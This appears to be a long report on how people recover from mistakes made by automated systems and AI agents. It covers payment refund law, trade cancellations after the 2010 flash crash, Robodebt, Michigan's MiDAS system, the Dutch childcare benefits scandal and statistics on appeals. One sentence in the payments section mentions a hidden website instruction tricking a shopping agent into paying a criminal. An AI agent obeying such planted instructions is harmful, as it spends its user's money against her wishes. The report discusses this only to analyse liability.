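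The woman with the wrong dishwasher could also ask her bank for her money back. If she paid by card, the bank may be able to make a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the shop's bank and usually from the shop. Her rights depend partly on whether the payment was authorised.

US consumers probably have to bear the loss when an AI agent makes a debit card payment or bank transfer they didn't intend. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials to make payments is presumed to have authorised its transfers, even those beyond what she intended, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). If she tells her bank that the agent no longer has her permission, later transfers will count as unauthorised, but she won't recover the money already spent.

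If a thief had stolen her login details and bought the same dishwasher, the payment would have been unauthorised. *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, also treats a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the credentials by fraud. A payment is harder to classify if a hidden instruction on a website tricks her agent into paying a criminal, because the criminal never has her credentials and she did give them to the agent that made the payment.

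Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, but this is a weak argument for a refund in the dishwasher case, because the bank sent the right amount to the right shop. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could end up bearing the risk of agents' mistakes. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) still considers it uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agents' payments.

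A credit card gives her a better chance. The payment is authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But US law also lets her dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so she would have to argue that she didn't accept the dishwasher. That argument becomes much weaker once she has installed it.

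Card networks also have their own dispute rules. Purchases by agents follow the ordinary rules for online card payments, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, a company that sells chargeback services. Chargeflow (2026) reports that Visa gave agent platforms new duties in October 2026 but didn't create separate dispute rules for them.

In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at most. A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If a customer approves a €600 payment to a shop on her phone, she has consented to it, even if she thought the dishwasher she was buying was narrower.

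If the agent paid without asking her, the answer depends more on what she had allowed it to do. EU law has no express equivalent of the American presumption about shared credentials, and the bank has to prove that she authorised the payment. A purchase within a spending limit she had set would probably count as authorised, while one above it might not. Even if the payment was unauthorised, the bank could refuse a refund if it showed that she had been grossly negligent in sharing her security codes.

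She has a simpler remedy under EU consumer law. A person who buys goods online generally has 14 days after delivery to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, although she usually has to pay to send the dishwasher back. She doesn't have to show who made a mistake or whether the payment was authorised. But the right excludes some things an agent might buy, such as a hotel room for specific dates or furniture made to order. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so an American buyer often depends on the shop's returns policy.

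Shops have a legitimate reason to resist a broader right to refunds for agents' mistakes. They can't see what the customer told her agent, so anyone who regretted a purchase could claim that the agent had misunderstood. A fixed period for returning unused goods avoids that dispute and limits how long the shop must wait before it can treat the sale as final.

### Cancelling trades after a crash

Stock exchanges can go further and cancel trades that both sides' computers completed as instructed. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 570 points in five minutes and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, described a stock that opened and closed above $40 but traded at one cent in between. Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.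 She said some automated orders to sell at any price had probably met one-cent offers to buy, which dealers posted as placeholders and never expected anyone to accept. She thought human involvement would likely have prevented those trades.

Exchanges already had rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. The version that the SEC (2009) announced seven months earlier let them consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last reported sale by at least 10 per cent for stocks under $25, 5 per cent for those between $25 and $50, and 3 per cent for more expensive ones. But the exchanges were allowed to set a higher threshold, and after the market closed on 6 May they chose 60 per cent. They cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least that far from the last trade at or before 2:40.

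The cancellations after the flash crash covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but many other trades at badly depressed prices stood. Suppose a stock was trading at $40 at 2:40, so that the cut-off for cancelling a sale was $16, or 60% below that price. An investor whose automatic order sold 100 shares at $15 got her shares back, while one whose order sold 100 shares at $17 got nothing back, even though she had received $2,300 less than they were worth at 2:40.

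Cancelling trades could also hurt people who hadn't made a mistake. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of the same shares at $10 and immediately resold them at $20. The exchange would cancel her purchase but not her resale, so she would owe 1,000 shares she no longer had. With the price back at $40, replacing them would cost her $40,000, twice what she had received from the resale.

### Why the exchanges gave up some discretion

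In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that removed much of the exchanges' freedom to choose the threshold for cancelling trades. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) set the threshold at 10 per cent for events involving five to 19 securities and 30 per cent for events involving 20 or more. If a sudden price move had paused trading in a single stock, the old thresholds of 10, 5 and 3 per cent applied, measured from the price that triggered the pause.

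Fixed thresholds made decisions faster. BATS, one of the exchanges, said the delay on 6 May came from deciding which percentage to use. Fixed thresholds also let traders work out which of their trades would stand, so that they could keep trading during a crisis. FOW reports that when firms' automated systems shut down on the afternoon of 6 May, the firms considered the possibility of cancelled trades, among other things, in deciding what to do. Uncertainty about reversal may have given some of them a reason to stay out of the market when it most needed buyers.

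The new rules still left the exchanges some choices, such as which earlier price to measure from in the largest events. Critics pointed out that a trader might deliberately cause an error in one more stock to push an event into the 30 per cent category. Four commenters wanted exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it, which would have spared the trader in the example from owing shares she didn't have. The SEC decided not to delay the new thresholds while it considered such changes. In 2013 US markets began using price bands that prevent many extreme trades, as some commenters had suggested.

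The thresholds were tested on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large trading firm, installed new software incorrectly. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and traded over 397 million shares, according to the SEC. Because the errors affected about 140 stocks, the 30 per cent threshold applied, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of them. Harley-Davidson's 12 per cent fall, for instance, was too small to qualify. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue by other firms.

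Schapiro said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*). Cancelling all the trades would have shifted much of the loss to people who had traded with Knight in good faith, including some who had already used the money or shares in other trades. It would also have given firms less reason to test their software.

Knight's case also shows a limitation of price thresholds, which identify only trades made at the wrong price. Knight's main problem was that it had made millions of trades it didn't want, mostly at prices close to normal. An AI agent that ordered 10,000 dishwashers at the usual price would make the same kind of mistake, and a rule based only on price would leave every order in place.

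### Stopping a smart contract

An exchange can cancel trades because it controls the market's records. People often use smart contracts to avoid relying on an institution with that power. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can easily rewrite.

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to have a way to end further transactions. They must also include functions that can reset, stop or interrupt the program. These duties fall on the seller of the application or, if there is no seller, on the business that deploys the contract for others. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* lists the other requirements, which include access controls and archives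 of the code and transaction data.

Suppose an insurer pays a weather company €2 for each sensor reading through a smart contract, and a faulty sensor sends the same reading 5,000 times. If the operator stops the smart contract after 3,000 payments, the insurer saves €4,000 but has already paid nearly €6,000 for duplicates. Article 36 doesn't require the smart contract to be able to return the money, or give the insurer a right to demand that someone stop it from running. The archived records would help the insurer prove its claim to a refund under the parties' agreement or ordinary law.

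The weather company also has an interest in finality. It may have agreed to automatic payment because it didn't trust the insurer to pay on time, and a stop control that the insurer could use freely would defeat that purpose. The access controls are therefore important because they determine who can interrupt the payments.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would remove Article 36's requirements, according to Taylor Wessing. A draft opinion from a European Parliament committee (2026) also calls the change a deletion, but Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes it as a move from mandatory requirements to harmonised standards. The EU institutions have not yet adopted a final text, so Article 36 remains in force.

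### Who can reverse what

| Rule | Who may ask | Time limit | Who bears the cost | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UETA, section 10** | An individual who made an error with someone else's software | Promptly after learning of it | The seller loses the sale | Purchases the buyer has used or benefited from |
| **UNCITRAL, Article 8** (where enacted) | The party whose system acted unexpectedly | None stated | The other party loses the deal | Deals the other party had no reason to question |
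| **US debit card and transfer refunds** | The account holder | Generally 60 days after the bank sends the statement | The bank, with part of the loss on a customer who reports late | Payments by an agent to which she gave her credentials, in most cases |
| **US credit card disputes** | The cardholder | 60 days after the first statement, for billing errors | Usually the merchant | Purchases she accepted and the shop delivered as agreed |
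| **EU payment refunds** | The payer | Without undue delay, and within 13 months | The bank, or the payer if she was grossly negligent | Most payments she consented to |
| **EU right of withdrawal** | A consumer who bought online | 14 days after delivery of goods | The seller refunds; the buyer usually pays for the return | Excluded purchases, such as hotel rooms for fixed dates |
| **Clearly erroneous trades** (2010 rules) | A trading firm, or the exchange itself | Exchange generally acts within 30 minutes of detecting the error | Whoever gained from the price, and traders left with half a deal | Most trades inside the price threshold |
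| **Data Act, Article 36** | Nobody gains a right to demand a stop | While the contract is running | The seller or deployer builds the control | Completed transactions |

None of these rules would restore the woman's wedding booking, since the mistaken transaction was between the man's agent and the village hall. Even if the man had a right to cancel his party, she couldn't exercise it for him. The rules also work best for things that are easy to replace, such as money, shares and unused dishwashers. If another family has booked the hall by the time he cancels, refunding him won't give her back her booking.

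## What inquiries and appeal statistics show about automated decisions

Australians who received a Robodebt notice already had many of the rights that newer laws on automated decisions provide. They could ask the benefits agency to review the debt and then appeal, free of charge, to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the agency's decision with its own. People were winning appeals there from 2016, but the agency kept using the same calculation until November 2019.

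### How people won while averaging continued

When a benefit recipient didn't explain a mismatch between her declared income and her employer's figure, Robodebt averaged the employer's figure to calculate a debt. According to passages from the 2023 inquiry report reproduced in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, on the website of the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, compliance officers had previously examined files, contacted recipients and sought information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. They had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier. A pilot had indicated that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

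In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a class action over Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a steady income.

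Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the tribunal, had reached much the same conclusion four years earlier. On 8 March 2017 he ruled that averaged data could not prove an overpayment. He told the agency to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The agency's lawyers found no legal error in his decision, and the agency didn't appeal. He ruled against averaging four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

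Each ruling settled only one person's debt. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes how the agency prevented the rulings from having a wider effect. The tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have had a public outcome, but the agency accepted its losses instead. It didn't tell other tribunal members about the earlier rulings or its decision not to appeal them, so the next claimant might have to make the same argument to someone who had never heard it. Nobody was responsible for systematically reviewing tribunal decisions and taking the important ones to senior officials. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the underlying law, dropped an appeal against a May 2018 ruling. An internal legal note had pointed out that the appeal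 would make the question of illegality public.

The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal doubted a debt because of averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's answer in Parliament, gives 424 instead of 431. In the cases where the tribunal accepted averaging, it hadn't considered the laws that might make the method unlawful. Even if all 545 cases involved different people, only about one in 800 people with a Robodebt obtained a ruling on the method.

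The Ombudsman could have exposed the fault for everyone else. But when the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging in 2017, the Department of Social Services at first withheld its own lawyers' 2014 advice that the practice was unlawful. It later supplied the advice but falsely assured the office that the agency had changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. Both departments then cited the report by Glenn, the Acting Ombudsman, to defend the scheme. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026).

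Averaging ended only after people went to court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The same tactic did not end Deanna Amato's case, because the government had taken her tax refund and she could still claim interest on it. That November the government conceded that her debt was invalid.

The Royal Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. That is strong evidence against relying on appeals to correct a system, although tribunals hearing the appeals did find the fault. An article Carney published in 2018, together with another tribunal ruling, led the Department of Social Services to seek outside legal advice. The draft advice confirmed that averaging was impermissible, but the department never had it finalised. Robodebt therefore shows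 that appeals can expose a fault without correcting it when officials can keep adverse rulings private and nobody can make them act on those rulings.

### What Australia repaid

The government refunded A$746 million and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia also approved a A$112 million settlement for about 394,000 people who had paid money they didn't owe. That averaged about A$284 each before legal costs.

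At the time, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants reopened the case and accused officials of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful or was reckless about it. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

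Of that sum, A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, or roughly A$3,500 each after the funder's commission. People from whom the government wrongly collected money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which requires evidence and allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Late registration closed in May 2026, so eligible people who missed the deadline get nothing more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual payments should begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme started.

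Some of the harm cannot be undone. A number of people who received these debts died by suicide. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died, provided that the debt materially contributed to the death. Beach wrote that no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering the scheme caused.

Pausing collection earlier could have prevented some of the damage. People still receiving benefits had 28 days from the debt notice to arrange repayment before the agency began deducting money from their payments. The tribunal took a median of 16 weeks to resolve Services Australia cases in 2023–24, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). If appeals took that long under Robodebt, someone who appealed on the day of the notice could have had money deducted for 12 weeks before winning. The Royal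 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff generally not start or continue collecting a debt while the person disputes it.

### Fraud findings without an investigator in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used similar arithmetic to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013, its MiDAS system compared benefit claims with employers' records, in some cases averaging a worker's pay for a quarter over 13 weeks. It then sent the worker a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within 10 days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

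Except for small overpayments, the penalty was four times the benefits in question, in addition to repayment and interest. A person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

She had 30 days to protest to the agency and could then ask for a hearing before a judge. But the agency sent many of its notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Some learned of the accusation only when the agency took their tax refunds or part of their wages. By then, they needed a good reason for appealing late.

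The agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone in 2015. After a federal lawsuit and critical audits, it re-examined about 62,800 findings. Software alone had made about 40,200 of them, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those. It also reversed 44 per cent of the 22,600 findings in which staff were involved. In total, about 44,000 of the re-examined findings, or 70 per cent, were false accusations.

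The review is much better evidence of an error rate than appeal results would be, because the agency looked at cases whether or not anyone had appealed. But the agency was judging its own work, and some people it cleared of fraud may still have received more than they were entitled to. The difference between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't prove that staff caught the software's mistakes, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

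Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 its Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state settled their class action for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in 2024. By then some of the accused had gone through bankruptcy, which a refund couldn't undo. The agency later agreed to pay $55 million in a separate case over pandemic benefits, in which claimants said it had collected disputed debts before deciding their appeals.

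### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance, usually in advance. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine. Officials then applied a rule that could ruin the parents selected. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators, whether an applicant was a Dutch national, had been used unlawfully.

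Officials read the law as all or nothing. A mother who received €10,000 towards her childcare costs but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share would have to repay the whole €10,000. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of families when it suspected their childcare agency of fraud. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused ordinary repayment plans to those it considered grossly negligent or dishonest. Nearly 70,000 parents applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

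Parents could object to the tax authority, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. The authority often took far longer than the law allowed to answer objections, and it left documents out of the files it gave to parents and judges. The larger problem was that the Council of State agreed with the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Because judges applied the same mistaken rule as officials, parents could lose even before an independent judge with full power to help them, and the reversal rate alone would have looked reassuring.

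The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") criticised the government, Parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The state has since paid each recognised parent at least €30,000, cleared many of their debts and allowed claims for further losses. Their children generally receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on age.

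Money cannot reverse what happened to families whose children went into care. Statistics Netherlands has counted more than 2,000 children of affected parents who were living away from home under a child protection order at some point since 2015. The count doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the debts. When the agency compared affected families with similar unaffected ones, it found no evidence that the scandal had made child protection measures more common overall. This average can't rule out that debt, eviction or a parent's breakdown led to the removal of particular children.

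For those children, cancelling the debt removes one cause of the separation but doesn't undo its effects. A girl who leaves home at four and returns at nine has spent five years growing up with other people. Compensation can pay for therapy or housing, but it can't restore those years with her family. If she has become attached to her foster parents, sending her back may hurt her again, so a court can't treat her return as a simple correction.

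### Appeals in American health insurance

Appeal statistics cover more ordinary decisions, such as those of Medicare Advantage insurers. These private companies provide public health cover to about 33 million older and disabled Americans. For many costly services, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, analyses what the insurers reported to the government.

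The insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials (about 470,000), and 80.7 per cent of those appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least partly.

Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate those decisions from ones made by clinicians or clerks. They also don't distinguish a request for a scan from a request for a nursing home stay, because the government did not collect that information before it began a pilot in 2026. Insurers hear the appeals that KFF counted, so the statistics show how often they changed their own decisions.

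The high success rate is easy to misread as meaning that insurers get four in five denials wrong. To see why it doesn't, let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the remaining denials that an appeal would have overturned. The share of all denials that would fall if everyone appealed is:

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

The first term is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9.3 per cent, which is the share of all denials that the insurers reversed. The total depends mostly on the unknown *u*, which describes the 88.5 per cent of denials that were not appealed.

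| If this share of unappealed denials would be overturned | Then this share of all denials would be overturned |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 35.8% |
| 80.7%, as among actual appeals | 80.7% |
| All | 97.8% |

The lower and upper bounds are therefore 9.3 and 97.8 per cent. An insurer could report the same appeal figures whether nearly all its denials were sound or nearly all were wrong.

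*u* could plausibly be low or high, depending on who appeals. Doctors may save their time for the strongest cases, which would leave mostly justified denials unchallenged. But patients who are too ill to appeal, or who don't know they can, may not pursue a strong case. Appeal rates differ so much between insurers that merit can hardly be the only explanation. People appealed 1.6 per cent of denials by Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, and 19.9 per cent of those by CVS.

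### Why a reversal isn't always an error

Mistakes may account for even less than 9.3 per cent of denials because, as KFF points out, some of the original requests may have lacked the required documents. If a doctor leaves out a test result, the insurer refuses the request and the doctor then sends the result, both the refusal and the reversal may be correct on the evidence available at the time. If missing documents explained half of the reversals, only 4.6 per cent of denials would have been demonstrably wrong when the insurer made them. New evidence complicated the disability figures in *Mathews* in the same way.

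An insurer might also overturn a denial because a dispute costs more than the treatment, or approve only part of what the doctor asked for. Centene overturned 95.5 per cent of the denials that people appealed, compared with 51.0 per cent at Kaiser. Centene's rate may be higher because it makes more mistakes, admits them sooner, or is stricter about paperwork the first time. Ranking insurers by how often they overturn appealed denials could penalize those that correct themselves most readily.

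A low reversal rate can also mislead. By March 2018 the Australian tribunal had decided 416 first appeals against Robodebts, leaving 265 debts unchanged, varying 10 and setting aside 141, according to Senate hearing figures reported by YourLifeChoices, a website for older Australians. SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* quotes a senator who thought that setting aside a third of the debts should raise concerns about the others. An official could have replied that independent review had left almost two-thirds unchanged.

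We now know that averaged data alone could not support any of these debts. Other evidence, such as payslips they had since supplied, may have shown that some of the 265 people did owe money, so the tribunal wasn't necessarily wrong about all of them. But the success rate depended on whether tribunal members questioned the method, and many didn't. A reversal rate measures how often a reviewer disagrees with a decision maker, so it is a poor measure of error when they share an assumption.

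Counts of successful appeals also don't measure what patients lost before the insurer reversed its denial. KFF's data record that an insurer eventually approved a treatment, but not whether the patient's condition got worse while she waited, or whether she had already paid for the treatment or gone without it.

### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain about platforms' moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. The platforms reported billions of moderation decisions over the same period, so users challenged only a small share, and the reversal rate does not show how many of the unchallenged decisions were wrong.

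Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an out-of-court body. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Very few people take a dispute this far, and those who do have usually lost already and still think they are right, so the figure doesn't mean that the platforms' own reviewers wrongly rejected half of all complaints.

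The way a body counts its cases can also raise the rate. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. Many of those were default rulings, made because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed post. A default ruling is good evidence that the platform didn't cooperate, but not that it misjudged the post, since the reviewers never saw it.

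For users, the 50 million reversals are the more important figure. Platforms restored many posts and accounts that would have stayed down without a complaint, which is a success for the law. But platforms can ignore out-of-court rulings, so a user can win and still not get her post back. Counting rulings in users' favour therefore overstates how many decisions platforms actually reversed.

### Checking the decisions that nobody appealed

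An independent reviewer can reduce the uncertainty by examining a random sample of all denials. For a report published in 2022, the inspector general of the US health department did this with 250 Medicare Advantage denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials, and more than eight in ten of those appeals succeeded.

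Those appeal figures alone were consistent with any rate of wrongful denial from about 6 to 98 per cent. The sample put the rate near the bottom of that range, far below the success rate on appeal, but that still means about one in eight denied requests should have been approved. The estimate covers one week in 2019 and doesn't measure the rate in 2024, when insurers may have used more automation. Repeating the exercise would not be very expensive, since a simple random sample of 400 denials would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20.

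Unlike sampling, the Australian inquiry could explain why errors persisted, because it had the power to demand emails and legal advice and to question the people who wrote them. Without those documents, Robodebt's tribunal losses could have looked like a series of unrelated disputes. But we can't estimate from three scandals how often automated systems fail.

Inquiries and statistics both show that most people don't appeal, and both give reason to doubt that organisations learn much from the appeals they lose. In Australia, the documents prove this failure to learn. The evidence from Medicare Advantage is less direct. Insurers have overturned more than 80 per cent of appealed denials every year since 2019. Whether the main reason is missing paperwork or bad decisions, they have had six years to ask for the paperwork more clearly or find the pattern in their decisions.

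The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four Australian agencies used tribunal results and found that none had published an agency-wide plan for learning from them. It recommended that agencies report quarterly to senior managers on how often the tribunal overturned their decisions, and on cases that the agency settled or the claimant withdrew. Settlements matter because an agency can hide a fault by conceding each case before anyone rules on it, as the Australian government tried to do in court.

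Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an Australian member of Parliament, calls for a law to govern automated decisions in the public service. In 2023 the Royal Commission had recommended considering such a law. Publishing rulings and reporting them to managers would make it harder for officials to say they hadn't known about a fault, but wouldn't force them to correct it. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, another way of spreading income over time. Two months later the department announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law.

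## Experiments on appeals and human override

Many laws are based on the assumption that a right of appeal makes an automated decision fairer and that a human reviewer makes it more accurate. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly in separate studies. The two sets of results should be kept separate because people can be satisfied with a review that corrects nothing, or feel unheard even when it corrects a mistake.

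### Whether a right to appeal makes a decision seem fairer

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation. Participants considered an unfavourable decision about a post, with either no appeal or one of several appeal designs, and then rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt. None of the appeal designs produced better ratings than having no appeal.

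Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod* that the situations were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore shows how people react to an appeal they are bound to lose. Participants also used their appeals to question the goal of moderating posts and the use of automation, and to complain that the system was inconsistent. A reviewer who can only restore one post cannot settle those complaints.

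In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had people choose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, whether the affected person could take part, and how long the review took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest.

Preferring one kind of review to another doesn't show that having an appeal makes the original process seem fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested that directly. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had just refused her or him a loan. The researchers randomly varied four things:

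- whether the bank explained the refusal;
- whether an employee checked the applications on which the system had low confidence;
- whether Kim could not appeal, could object and add information, or could ask a different human for a completely new decision;
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

The right to appeal made the procedure seem considerably fairer, accounting for about 14 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings that the other features did not explain (partial eta squared of 0.14). The two kinds of appeal had similar effects. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received (partial eta squared of 0.22). Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed.

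Part of the effect of appeals is unsurprising, because one of the seven questions about the procedure asked whether Kim could get the decision corrected. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated how much say Kim had below zero in every version. The rating was −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 when Kim could object and add information.

The two experiments may have produced different results because they covered different stages of the appeal process. Kim hadn't appealed yet and might still win, whereas participants in the social media experiment had written appeals that changed nothing. If so, offering an appeal improves an organisation's reputation for fairness mainly before people lose their appeals.

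### What people want from a review

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received a mock letter from their city, which had supposedly used AI to help identify their home as an illegal holiday rental. The letter was a first warning, with a possible penalty of up to €21,750. The researchers based the case on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use.

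All the interviewees wanted to know why the system had picked them. The explanation listed weights, such as +3.87 for the street code and +0.63 for floor area, which didn't help them work out what they had done wrong. One replied, "Don't give me these numbers", and asked for a concrete reason. Only people with experience in AI fairness saw much use for details of the model. Others wanted to contest the facts, the policy or the city's right to use AI.

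Many participants wanted an independent third party who understood both law and data science. They thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group, and they objected to having to prove their innocence. A few wanted compensation for the time that contesting a decision would take, and one thought employees should contest the AI's result before sending the letter.

Other work supports the request for help. In workshops for *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), social media users asked for representation, communication and compassion. *Contestability on the Margins* recommends more resources for the intermediaries who help people deal with public services, and suggests that systems could offer to connect applicants with them. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes an interface, developed with social counsellors, for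 understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. A counsellor who sees many cases may also notice a repeated fault that each client would take for a personal mistake.

People may prefer a human reviewer partly for tactical reasons. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, found that this preference was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives. They suggest that a human seems easier to influence than a machine. That is a sensible reason for someone facing a penalty to want a human, but it doesn't show that the human would judge the case more accurately.

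*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which 223 participants judged a human working with AI to be more able and benevolent than AI alone. People who thought the decision maker was able and honest also tended to think the process was fair. In the loan experiment, by contrast, adding an employee made no difference, perhaps because that employee checked only the uncertain cases. Neither study measured whether the human corrected anything, so a city could get the better ratings even if its reviewer approved every result.

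### An appeal experiment with real outcomes

Atreja and colleagues studied real appeals in a four-month field experiment on r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million members. When banned users appealed, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two processes. Some used Reddit's ordinary system, which sends appeals straight to the volunteer moderators. The others first had to answer questions about what they had done and whether they understood the community's rules.

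About 70 per cent of the second group gave up before the moderators saw their appeals, yet the moderators lifted roughly the same number of bans in both groups. If the questions had put people off at random, successful appeals should have fallen by about 70 per cent. Most people with a good chance of success must have persevered, or else their answers persuaded the moderators more often.

Successful appeals in this experiment didn't necessarily correct errors, because moderators considered whether users had reflected on their behaviour and may have forgiven some whose bans were justified. The result is also a poor guide to benefit appeals, because a questionnaire that discourages insincere Reddit users could equally discourage a claimant who is ill, has lost her payslips or can't read the form.

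### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best field evidence on whether reviewers catch a system's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using government records to predict whether the family will come to the agency's attention again or a child will enter care. If the predicted risk of entering care is 18 or higher, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

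The tool miscalculated some scores because its database queries wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

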